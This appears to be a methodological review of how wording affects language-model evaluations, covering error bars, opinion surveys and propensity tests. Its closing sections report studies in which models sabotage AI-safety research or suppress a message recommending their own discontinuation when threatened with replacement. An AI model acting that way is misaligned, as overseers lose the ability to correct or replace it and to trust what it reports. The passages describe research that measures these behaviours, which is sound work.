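Real errors aren't independent, because some questions are harder than others. The calculation only shows how little we can conclude from the gap. GPT-OSS-20B's gap of 61 points is about what occasional errors would produce even if rewording had no effect on average accuracy. Thakur and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which they say removes sampling noise, but they didn't repeat any prompts to check.

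Their comparison of different kinds of rewording is better evidence. Splitting a problem into sub-questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding whitespace did so for only 11.7%. The ranking of the 32 kinds by harm was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Independent random errors would give a correlation near zero, so some kinds of rewording do cause more errors than others.

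The results may agree across models because the models share a weakness, such as losing track of the main question among several smaller ones, or because the rewordings are faulty. If splitting a problem often removes a needed fact, every model will fail on those versions, and splitting will look harmful for all of them. The second language model was supposed to discard such versions, but Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked its decisions or the judge's.

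When the same model wrote the rewordings but a different one checked and judged, the share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to 36.2%. About a fifth of the measured harm therefore depended on the choice of checker and judge. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed, which supports the paper's claim about which models are more fragile.

Qwen3-8B's low score on GSM8K suggests a further problem. It scored 48.0% in the original wording, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured about 91% for the same model, even with answers in JSON. One possible cause is a limit on response length, in which case a rewording that led the model to reason for longer could turn a right answer into a wrong one without confusing the model. One rewording even gave the formula for the cost of 4 apples at $3 and 2 oranges at $5, and Qwen3-8B still got the answer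 wrong.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on the wording, because they lose more from rewording than they gain. That imbalance is largely arithmetic, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points but can lose 95. On GSM8K, the two strongest models had the narrowest gaps, at 61 points each, compared with 88 for Mistral 7B.

A similar effect may explain part of what Xie and colleagues call a scaling law, the finding that scores varied less across the 11 versions of an instruction when their average was higher. One very poor response among ten good ones both lowers the average and increases the variation, so some relationship would appear whatever caused the poor response.

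### How far the studies can be reconciled

The main reason the two studies disagree is that they use different measures. Hua and colleagues emphasize average accuracy, which hardly changes when errors shift from one question to another. Thakur and colleagues count every question whose result changes at least once. By that measure, about 27% of questions changed across Hua and colleagues' 12 templates and about 75% across Thakur and colleagues' larger set of rewordings, so the studies are closer but still far apart.

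Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each study reworded. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and labels around a question but not the question itself, while Thakur and colleagues rewrote the question. Rewriting the question gave the tested model more ways to misread it and the rewriting model more ways to introduce errors.

For clean paraphrases, Hua and colleagues' results largely agree with those of Romanou and colleagues in *Brittlebench*. Without examples in the prompt, paraphrasing lowered the scores of Claude and the open models in *Brittlebench* by at most 1.2 points. Hua and colleagues' judged scores on ARC-Challenge mostly had standard deviations of about 1 point or less. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is the clear exception.

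The way answers were checked explains the dramatic results on ARC-Challenge, and probably much of the harm from stray characters in small models. It can't explain everything, because Claude still lost almost 3 points when the text was damaged after Romanou and colleagues excluded unreadable answers, and Thakur and colleagues already used a judge model.

The effect of rewording also depends on the model, but no simple rule about size or age fits the evidence. Llama 2's scores were fairly stable when a judge graded its answers, while paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's scores more than those of much smaller Qwen models. Thakur and colleagues tested no leading commercial model, so the gap they found is little evidence of how the strongest systems would do.

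Reasoning mode is the least tested explanation for GPT-5's unusual result. The models in Thakur and colleagues' study reasoned step by step and still changed their answers, and the same kind of reasoning barely reduced Claude's losses. But none of these studies compared GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning on the same altered questions, so the setting could still account for much of the result.

Two inexpensive checks would settle much of the dispute about the 75-point gap. Researchers could ask people to solve a sample of the rewordings that most models failed, especially those with sub-questions. If people fail too, the fault is in the rewording. Researchers could also run the original prompt 21 times and calculate the gap between the worst and best scores. Only the part of the 75-point gap above this baseline could be due to wording.

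## Which wording should count

When a score changes with the wording, the tester has to decide which score represents the model. The candidates are the score in one fixed wording, the average over many wordings, and the score in the best wording found for each model. They can favour different models, as in this invented example:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
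| A | 70 | 62 | 81 | 71 | 81 |
| B | 74 | 73 | 75 | 74 | 75 |

Model B leads by 4 points with wording 1 and by 3 on average, but model A leads by 6 if each model gets its best wording.

Psychologists distinguish typical performance, how well someone usually does, from maximal performance, the best they can do. Someone choosing a model for everyday work mostly needs to know its typical performance, but judging whether a model could carry out a cyberattack requires knowing its maximal performance.

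### One fixed wording

Write S(w) for the accuracy a model would have in wording w if it answered every possible question of the kind being tested. A test with a single wording, w₁, estimates S(w₁). The argument for using it is about fairness:

1. A comparison is fair if every model works under the same conditions.
2. Models that receive the same text work under the same conditions.
3. A difference between their scores therefore reflects a difference between the models.

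The second premise is the weak one, because the same wording can suit one model and not another. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using well over 100 paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically written paraphrases, they found a pair of paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. But 200 paraphrases make about 20,000 pairs, so finding one such pair doesn't show that these reversals are typical.

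Some of their largest effects also look like errors in how the answers were checked. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say which of two words was longer, its accuracy was 4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Putting the words in quotation marks raised it to 70%.

A benchmark's own wording isn't neutral either. Four early OpenAI models scored higher with the original instructions than their estimated average over all paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

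A fixed wording is the right choice when the claim is about that wording. A company that will put every customer's message inside the same prompt should test the model with that prompt, and the model's score with other wordings is irrelevant.

### The average over many wordings

The average estimates the mean of S(w) over a population of wordings. The argument for using it is that people phrase the same request in many ways. If no phrasing is more correct than the others, a model's typical performance is the score it would get on a randomly chosen one. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers publish this average when they present a new model.

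Nobody has defined the population of wordings that a model's average score should cover. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of five clear wordings and 60% on each of five clumsy ones. Its average is 70%, but it rises to about 74% if the tester drops three of the clumsy wordings. It is best to sample wordings from real users' requests. If that isn't possible, the tester should settle on the rule for generating them before seeing any scores.

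A few bad paraphrases probably have little effect on how models rank. Mizrahi and colleagues had a model write paraphrases, and people rejected 10% to 16% of them. Removing these left the order of the tested models almost unchanged on all but one task, where the benchmark's scoring script seems to have been faulty.

### The best wording for each model

This score estimates the highest S(w) that any wording would give. It is based on the premises that a model can solve a kind of problem if it reliably does so when asked in one way, and that its failures in other wordings may come from the wording. People with a strong motive, such as developers or attackers, will search for a wording that works. A low score in one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something dangerous.

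The main objection to counting the best wording is that the result depends on how hard the tester searched, and even a long search may miss the best wording. Testers should therefore use the same search method and number of attempts for every model.

A wording can also include part of the solution. Adding "remember that 2028 is a leap year" to the library question would raise scores, but the model would no longer have to notice the leap year on its own. The new prompt isn't equivalent to the original, and a search based only on scores will tend to select prompts like it.

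Typical and maximal performance can be very far apart. On one rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B shared first place with a best score of 74%, but they averaged only 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues combine the two figures as

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

which gives Falcon 0.74 × 0.43 ≈ 0.32. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, uses all three measures. The combined score is convenient for ranking, but no user would experience an accuracy of 32%, so the best and the average are more informative separately.

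### Personas, threats and politeness

In most controlled tests, adding a phrase meant to make the model try harder has little effect on the overall score, though many people look for better wording this way.

Kassis compared profiles of scientific professions (median length about 2,500 words) with "You are a helpful assistant" as prompts for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Over 4,488 science questions from nine tasks, the matching profile changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). A profile of an unrelated profession scored 0.3 points higher than the matching one. With the full profiles, each successful call cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. Kassis also cites Basil and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent benefit from expert personas in six other models.

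The profiles did more harm when the model worked as an agent. On 60 bioinformatics problems, it solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without. The software resends the system prompt at every step, so the model reaches the token limit sooner when the prompt is long. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts ran out of tokens or time, compared with 61 without it. Among first-run attempts that finished, the success rates were almost identical (87.9% and 87.8%), although the prompt also affected which attempts finished.

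A tester who scored failed calls as wrong answers could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, calls to the provider failed much more often with the short prompt. On first attempts alone, the model answered 54.0% of questions correctly with the short prompt and 71.6% with the profile, a difference of 17.6 points. After Kassis retried the failed calls, the figures were 71.4% and 72.2%.

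Politeness can have large effects on a model's accuracy on single questions, but these effects cancel out over a whole test. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 100 times each, beginning some prompts with "Please" and others with "I order you". Accuracy on individual questions differed by up to 60 points, in both directions, far more than chance would produce in 100 attempts. The difference over the whole set was minimal.

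Threats and rewards gave a similar result. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), the same researchers tested eight additions to the prompt on five models, including a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. On GPQA Diamond, five of the 40 comparisons with the prompt alone were statistically significant, and the effects were mostly small. On 100 engineering questions, ten comparisons were significant. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by almost 10 points. A fake email about shutting the model down lowered the scores of both Gemini models tested, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

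Asking for step-by-step reasoning has a better record, but its value depends on the model and the task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025), Sprague, Yin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that it helps mainly with mathematics and logic. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. The step-by-step prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score by 13.5% and Claude Sonnet 3.5's by 11.7%. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained only about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 3.3% worse.

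The same instruction can raise a model's average score while making the model less dependable. It lowered by 17.2% the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts. The instruction might therefore suit a tester interested in typical performance better than one who needs the same correct answer every time.

Apart from Gemini 3.8 Flash, these models date from 2024 and 2025. The results still suggest that a tester can leave out personas, tips and threats when measuring typical performance. When measuring maximal performance, a tester can try them with little effort, but needs to confirm any apparent success on new questions.

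### Choosing a wording and reporting its score

Luck with the test questions often decides which wording scores highest. Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings on 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each wording. Each measured score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 8.6 points too high on average. The errors are partly shared, however, because every wording is tested on the same questions. If half the error variance is shared, the best score would still be about 6 points too high on average, and the tester would report about 76% for a model that gets 70%.

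Running more wordings makes this worse, because each one is another chance to get a lucky score. The remedy is to choose the wording on one set of questions and report its score on another, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a method for getting more out of a limited supply of questions. After the search for prompts ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist and takes a fresh pool of questions. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, using one part to weight each prompt and the other to score the prompts, then averages the results. On MMLU-Pro, with eleven open models, using SIREN could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

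However, in their main experiments, better prompts get barely more weight than worse ones. Each weight is proportional to e^s, where s is the prompt's score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 80% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 70%. This makes the result closer to the shortlist's average score than to its best score. A different setting would concentrate the weight on the best prompt.

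Choosing a wording on one set of questions also assumes that another set would lead to a similar choice. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested this with 20 prompts, three small models and two benchmarks, using five random subsets of questions at each sample size. With 200 MMLU questions, the prompt rankings for Qwen2.5-7B had an average correlation of 0.86 between subsets, but only one of the ten pairs of subsets had the same best prompt. For Mistral 7B, the best prompt was different in each of the five subsets.

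These findings are compatible because the bad prompts did badly every time, while the good ones were nearly tied. A user who picks the wrong one of several nearly tied prompts gets only slightly worse results. The mistake matters more to someone who claims that a particular phrase works best.

The results on the other benchmark, GSM8K, are harder to trust. The prompts selected for Qwen2.5-7B scored between 23% and 35%, but Pushkin and colleagues measured about 89% for a Qwen2.5 7B model without a special prompt. A likely cause of the low scores is that some responses were unfinished or the scoring program couldn't read them. If so, the rankings partly reflect which prompts produced answers the program could read.

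Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound:

lower bound = mean score − standard deviation / √(number of subsets)

A selection rule that penalizes prompts whose scores vary did better than choosing the prompt with the highest mean in six of 18 comparisons, did worse in four and tied in eight. Its largest gain, 8.4 points, came from Qwen on GSM8K. These results give little reason to prefer the rule, and using a larger set of questions is a safer choice.

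### Error bars that include the wording

Most error bars cover only the choice of questions. If a model gets 80% of 625 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 625) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. Now suppose that the model's accuracy also varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. With V wordings,

standard error = √(1.6² + 3²/V)

The standard error is √(2.56 + 9) = 3.4 points with one wording and √(2.56 + 0.9) ≈ 1.9 points with ten. The usual 95% interval of ±3.1 points should therefore have been ±6.7 with one wording, and would be about ±3.6 with ten.

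With one wording, the error stays above 3 points however many questions the tester adds. Four times as many would halve the first part of the error to 0.8, but the total would still be √(0.64 + 9) ≈ 3.1.

Testing ten wordings doesn't require ten times as many responses. The tester can assign each question to one of the ten at random, so each wording gets 62 or 63 questions. The model still gives 625 responses, and the standard error is still about 1.9. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average for OpenAI's models in a similar way, choosing a random paraphrase for each question.

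The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The claim is about wordings in general. If it concerns one particular prompt, the 3 points aren't an error at all.
- The ten wordings are a random sample of equivalent ones. Ten paraphrases that one model wrote in a single response may be too similar, which would make the error look smaller than it is.
- The 3 points are the real variation between wordings. Scores on a limited number of questions also differ by chance, so the tester has to subtract that part. Even then, an estimate from ten wordings can easily be off by a quarter.
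- The effects of questions and wordings are independent and add up.

The last assumption is false for individual questions, since a wording can help with one and hurt with another. Sadrieh found that this interaction accounts for 54% of the variability on single examples. It has little effect on the calculation, because the gains and losses largely average out over hundreds of questions. The fuller formula in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* divides the interaction by the number of questions times the number of wordings.

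A comparison of two models needs a different calculation. If both take the test in the same wordings, a wording that lowers both scores by 3 points doesn't affect the gap between them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners' responses, likewise distinguishes errors that shift every score from errors that change the ranking.

The 3 points are also only an example. In *Hidden Measurement Error*, accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the questions still contributed 1.6 points of error, the total error would be about 1.7 points with one wording and 1.6 with ten, so extra wordings would barely reduce it. On a safety benchmark in the same paper, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording for less than 0.5%. A small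 pilot with a few wordings and judges shows how to spend the rest of the budget.

### Estimating the whole range from few runs

An average doesn't show how badly a model does with its worst wordings, but testing every wording takes a lot of computation. Running 100 wordings on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take about 1.4 million responses. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the wordings from a small share of these responses.

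The method first picks pairs of a wording and a question, so that every wording and every question appears about equally often. The model under test answers only those. The program then fits a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is how well the wording works and β is how hard the question is. If a wording has θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance with β = 2. The program uses these probabilities to fill in the missing pairs, then averages the real and predicted results for each wording. Better versions estimate θ from features of the text, so results from one wording also help estimate θ for similar wordings.

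Sorting the estimated scores gives the whole distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues take the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user who knows little about prompting would get. For 100 wordings on MMLU, PromptEval estimated such percentiles accurately with about as much computation as two ordinary runs. Within a single task, 200 responses were usually enough to estimate the median, but the extremes needed more. PromptEval is therefore better suited to estimating typical performance than maximal performance.

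The formula also assumes that a wording that is better for one question is better for all of them, which contradicts the findings of Sadrieh and the politeness experiment. The proof that the estimates converge on the true values requires the formula to be correct. The experiments are more reassuring because they compared the estimates with complete results from real models.

Those complete results show that wording matters more when a test is narrow, which helps explain why studies of wording disagree. Across all of MMLU, the scores of 15 open models varied relatively little over 100 wordings, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was consistently the best. Within a single subject, most models' best and worst scores were about 10 points apart on average.

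Later methods reduce the number of responses needed in other ways, but don't replace PromptEval. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, so it needs up to five times fewer. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. Neither method estimates how much results vary between wordings. SIREN compares prompts, but its purpose is to correct for having searched among them.

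### What to publish

Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the reports on GPT-4, Gemini and several other well-known models didn't disclose the instructions used in their tests. Nobody outside those companies could repeat the results exactly. A repeatable result needs:

- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt, the format instruction and any examples in their order
- every wording the tester tried, including the rejected ones, with the rule for generating them and the questions used to choose among them
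- the benchmark's version, the questions sampled and any questions left out
- the exact model version, the provider, the dates, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limits on tokens and time
- the extraction code or the judge's prompt, any corrections to them, and the treatment of unreadable answers and failed calls
- the result for each question, wording and run, with a statement of what the error bars cover

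The results for each question are the most useful item, because other researchers can use them to calculate the average or a new error bar, or to find the best wording, without running the model again.

The settings a tester requests may not match what the model does. Kassis requested minimal reasoning for one comparison, but the usage logs still recorded reasoning tokens from the provider's model. Kassis therefore described it as a comparison of requested settings, not as a test without reasoning. When a published score lacks details like these, Ulurmak and Kurban keep only a narrower claim in words and don't compare the number with other papers' results.

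## Tests of opinions and behaviour, which have no answer key

No tester can store the correct answer to "Should cities limit rent increases?", because people reasonably disagree about it. Nor is there a key for a test of propensity, which is how readily a model behaves in some way when it is free not to. A tester can still check three things:

- whether the checker classified the response correctly. If a model argues for both sides and the checker records "agree", the result is wrong.
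- whether the response recurs under equivalent wordings.
- whether the result predicts behaviour elsewhere, such as what the model writes when a user asks for an essay about rents.

A test can do well on one of these and leave another open. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about seven ambiguous pictures. Each model received three equivalent wordings of the instructions three times, which gave 63 stories per model. Judge models then rated the stories, and on a sample of 90 their ratings closely matched those of human experts. This agreement supports the judge models' ratings, but it doesn't show that a model whose stories handle aggression badly would also handle it badly elsewhere. Dzega and colleagues also point out that a model might avoid hostile content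 because it can infer that the task is a psychological test.

### Neutral questions, leading questions and deliberate changes

A neutral question, such as "Should cities limit rent increases?", doesn't favour any answer. A leading question steers towards one, often by treating a disputed claim as settled, as in "Why do so many cities still refuse to protect tenants?" In a deliberate experimental change, the tester compares prompts that differ in one respect chosen in advance.

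Loaded wording is a fault when the tester reports the response as the model's own view. It is useful for testing whether a model goes along with its users, as long as the test also includes a neutral version and one that leans the other way ("Why do so many cities still punish landlords?"). Suppose a model supports rent limits in 80% of its responses to the pro-tenant question, 60% to the neutral one and 40% to the pro-landlord one. Only the 60% describes the model's default position, and the 40-point difference between the two loaded versions measures how far the user's view moves it.

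Neutral questions are hard to write. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two sets of prompts about six political subjects, including immigration and the war between Russia and Ukraine. One set put a phrase into a fixed template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set from a detailed description of each subject and some real users' prompts. For the same model, subject and user stance, the two sets gave systematically different estimates of the model's political leaning. The difference was clearest for prompts meant to be neutral, where the templates made the model appear to lean toward whatever the inserted phrase suggested.

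Readers scored 0.69 out of 1 at identifying the intended stance in the templates and 0.97 in the model-written prompts. This is a good reason to prefer the model-written prompts, but it doesn't prove they were neutral.

A tester model can also turn an ordinary task into a leading one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.) The tester played the users and the software, and its instructions told it to look for misalignment (behaviour that departs from the intended goals). One control task was to improve a model's performance in mathematics. The tester sometimes changed this to teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of giving teaching advice, and the models under test sometimes refused. The researchers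 had to remove the instruction to look for misalignment from some versions of the test. The tester's instructions for a control task should therefore describe the task without naming the behaviour being tested for.

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a forum post, Kimi K2.5 reported wrongdoing in 65% of runs when a legal document in its files described surveillance. When the investigators replaced that content with something mundane, the rate dropped to zero. This is strong evidence that the surveillance triggered the reports. DeepSeek v3.2 never reported anything, so the scenario didn't push every model to report wrongdoing.

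### The argument over forced choice

Early tests of models' opinions mostly used questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 papers that had given this test to language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

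Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten then-current models without that pressure. Even the most compliant model failed to choose an option about a quarter of the time, and four models never chose one. In 95 of the 100 invalid responses that the researchers read, the model said it could not express an opinion, but only six were outright refusals. In 63, it gave arguments for both sides, which is a reasonable response to a disputed statement.

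They then tried increasingly forceful prompts, from an instruction to reply only with the option label to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models chose an option at least 80% of the time with every version, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the prompt included threats. The same wording can therefore produce a full set of answers from one model and only a handful from another, so their scores would be based on different statements.

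Even when models did choose, small changes to the question moved their results. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective" moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 (negative means left) and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5 (negative means libertarian). Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. Both models stayed on the libertarian left throughout, so the test gave a repeatable general direction but an unreliable position.

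Röttger and colleagues asked the models for texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance, to see whether the options the models chose predicted what they would write. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched people's on 199 of 200 texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test that it mostly disagreed with in writing, and Mistral did so for 23. Neither model did the reverse for any statement.

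That one-way pattern looks more like an answering habit than a change of opinion. The models may agree too readily when they see a list of options, or disagree too readily in essays. A tester can check for this by pairing each statement with its opposite, such as "The rich pay too little tax". Agreeing with both would be a contradiction, but disagreeing with both would not, since the model's position may be that the rich pay about the right amount.

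Forcing a choice can still be justified, because without it many models give the tester nothing to score. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and tractable basis for comparing models on a large scale, while accepting that it misses the detail of open responses. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that open responses needed orders of magnitude more computing time than a restricted choice. Some software also forces a choice in normal use, such as a program that uses a model to sort messages into two folders.

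But agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that any of them predicts what a model will write for a user, and in Röttger and colleagues' experiment about a third of the answers did not carry over. Forcing also removes neutrality, which may be the model's usual position. A forced choice is therefore justified when the real use forces one, and otherwise the options should include a way out:

> Statement: "Cities should limit rent increases." Reply with one letter only. A: agree. B: disagree. C: neither, or no view.

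C then counts as a result, not a failure to answer. Offering C may make the model choose it more often, as offering "I abstain" did in Moon's experiment, so the tester should report the share of C answers along with the split between A and B.

Open responses avoid this problem but need a judge. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asks models for at most 50 words on a political issue without asking directly for their own opinion, which reduces refusals. Three judge models score each response on a five-point scale, and the median is the final score. The judges don't see which model wrote the response or which experimental condition produced it, so this information can't bias their scores.

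*Framing the Narrative* resubmits some prompts up to five times if the model refuses or gives no readable rating. This can force answers without making it obvious. A model that refuses 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74 of answering at least once in six attempts, so it would seem to have a view on about three-quarters of the issues. The paper therefore reports refusal rates from the first attempt only.

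### Whether opinions are less stable than facts

Röttger and colleagues had no factual questions for comparison, so the instability they found could have been ordinary prompt sensitivity. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three factual tests and three opinion surveys, and changed the prompts in seven ways. Average consistency, the share of prompt variants that produced a question's most common answer, was 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on opinions.

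| What changed | Factual | Opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Changing the option order reduced consistency the most by far, but the size of the effect may partly reflect how the answers were counted. When the order changes, "agree" may be option A in one version and option D in another, so the checker has to record the option's text, not its letter. Suppose a model chooses "agree" in all four rotations of a four-option list. Its consistency is 1 if the checker tracks the text and 0.25 if it tracks the letter. A model that always replies "A" would score 0.25 by text and 1 by letter.

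Kamal and colleagues converted substituted labels, such as numbers, back to the original options. When they shuffled the options of factual questions, they kept track of the correct one. They describe no such step for shuffled survey options, which have no correct answer. The consistency of 0.485 on factual questions is also suspiciously low. Gemma-2 9B got about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions right when Hua and colleagues used a judge model, and a model that keeps choosing the right option should be far more consistent. So the checker may have counted answers by letter rather than by content for both kinds of question. Publishing the choices by content would show whether it did.

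The main finding holds without the option-order results. Average consistency is then 0.910 on factual questions and 0.863 on opinion questions, which narrows the gap from 0.062 to 0.046. Layout accounts for nearly half of the remaining gap. When only the wording changed, answers to opinion questions were nearly as consistent as answers to factual ones.

The measure may also exaggerate how unstable the opinions are. It counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a full change, the same as a move from "agree" to "strongly disagree". For a survey with an ordered scale, a tester should also report how far answers move and how often they cross the midpoint. Those figures would have shown whether the models changed sides or only held the same position more or less strongly.

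### Measuring what changes a behaviour

Asking a model whether it would hide a message from its employer only produces another opinion, so testers build a scenario in which the model could hide one. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, used 11 scenarios in which models could engage in "unsanctioned" behaviour, roughly actions that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. A judge model decides whether the assistant suppressed that message. The researchers gave the judge a specific description of the unsanctioned behaviour in each scenario and revised its instructions until it rarely made mistakes.

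They then varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model that pursues its own goals. Examples are a threat to replace the model and a sign that people will review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about how to behave. A program set each factor at random, independently of the others. The study covered 23 models and 628,653 samples.

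Researchers vary the factors because a rate on its own has too many possible explanations. If a model suppresses the message in 3% of runs, it may be protecting itself, or it may just be bad at sorting messages. If it suppresses the message just as often when nothing threatens it, self-protection is a poor explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues report each effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and

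odds ratio = odds with the factor / odds without it

An increase from 1% to 5% and an increase from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but their odds ratios differ. The first raises the odds from 0.0101 to 0.0526, a ratio of 5.2, while the second raises them from 1 to 1.17, a ratio of 1.17. An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles the rate when the behaviour is rare, for example from 1% to about 2%, but it raises a rate of 50% only to about 67%.

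The statistical formula also assumes that the effects multiply. If the odds start at 1 to 99, and one factor doubles them while another triples them, they become 6 to 99, a rate of 5.7%. This assumption makes it possible to compare 12 factors at once, but the formula would miss a factor that matters only in combination with another, such as a threat that affects a model only when nobody is watching.

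Three kinds of instruction had the largest effects: giving the model a goal in the system prompt, telling it not to act in ways people wouldn't approve of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. A conflict between the model's goals and those of the people in the scenario had a similarly large effect. When a stated goal or a conflict clearly affected a model in a scenario, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything had little effect, though the scenarios made this less prominent than threats and conflicts.

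To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the formula's fit to the data. Write S for the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N for the improvement from the others alone and B for the improvement from both together. Then

strategic share = (S − N + B) / 2B

If S = 60, N = 50 and B = 100, the share is 110/200 = 55%. The real shares averaged slightly over half and mostly fell between 30% and 70%. So the models' behaviour depended about equally on strategic considerations and on things like the system prompt's instructions about how to act. There was no clear trend with capability.

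People can disagree about what a response means even when it has been classified correctly. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be harmless, because a serious disagreement is a good reason to ask. The odds ratios for these models are very large partly because the rate of unsanctioned behaviour without a conflict is close to zero. A rise from 0.1% to 2% would give a ratio of about 20, even though the model would still send the email 98% of the time.

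When a behaviour is rare, a judge model's false alarms can also outnumber the real cases. In Souly and colleagues' tests, people reviewed a subset of the transcripts that the judge had flagged for sabotage, and all of them were false alarms. If sabotage occurs in 1 run in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs, there will be about ten false alarms for each real case. For rare behaviours, people should therefore read every positive result, or at least a random sample large enough to estimate how many are real.

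### Scenarios tuned until the behaviour appears

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first scenarios, so they changed the scenarios until it appeared. Other researchers do the same, and it is a fair way to show that a behaviour can happen. But using such a scenario to explain the behaviour it was tuned to produce is a mistake called circular analysis.

Suppose a tester writes a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model, and the model behaves well. The tester keeps the threat and revises the rest until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. This is weak evidence that the model was protecting itself, because the tester chose that version for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour with the threat present, and almost any change would probably have lowered the rate.

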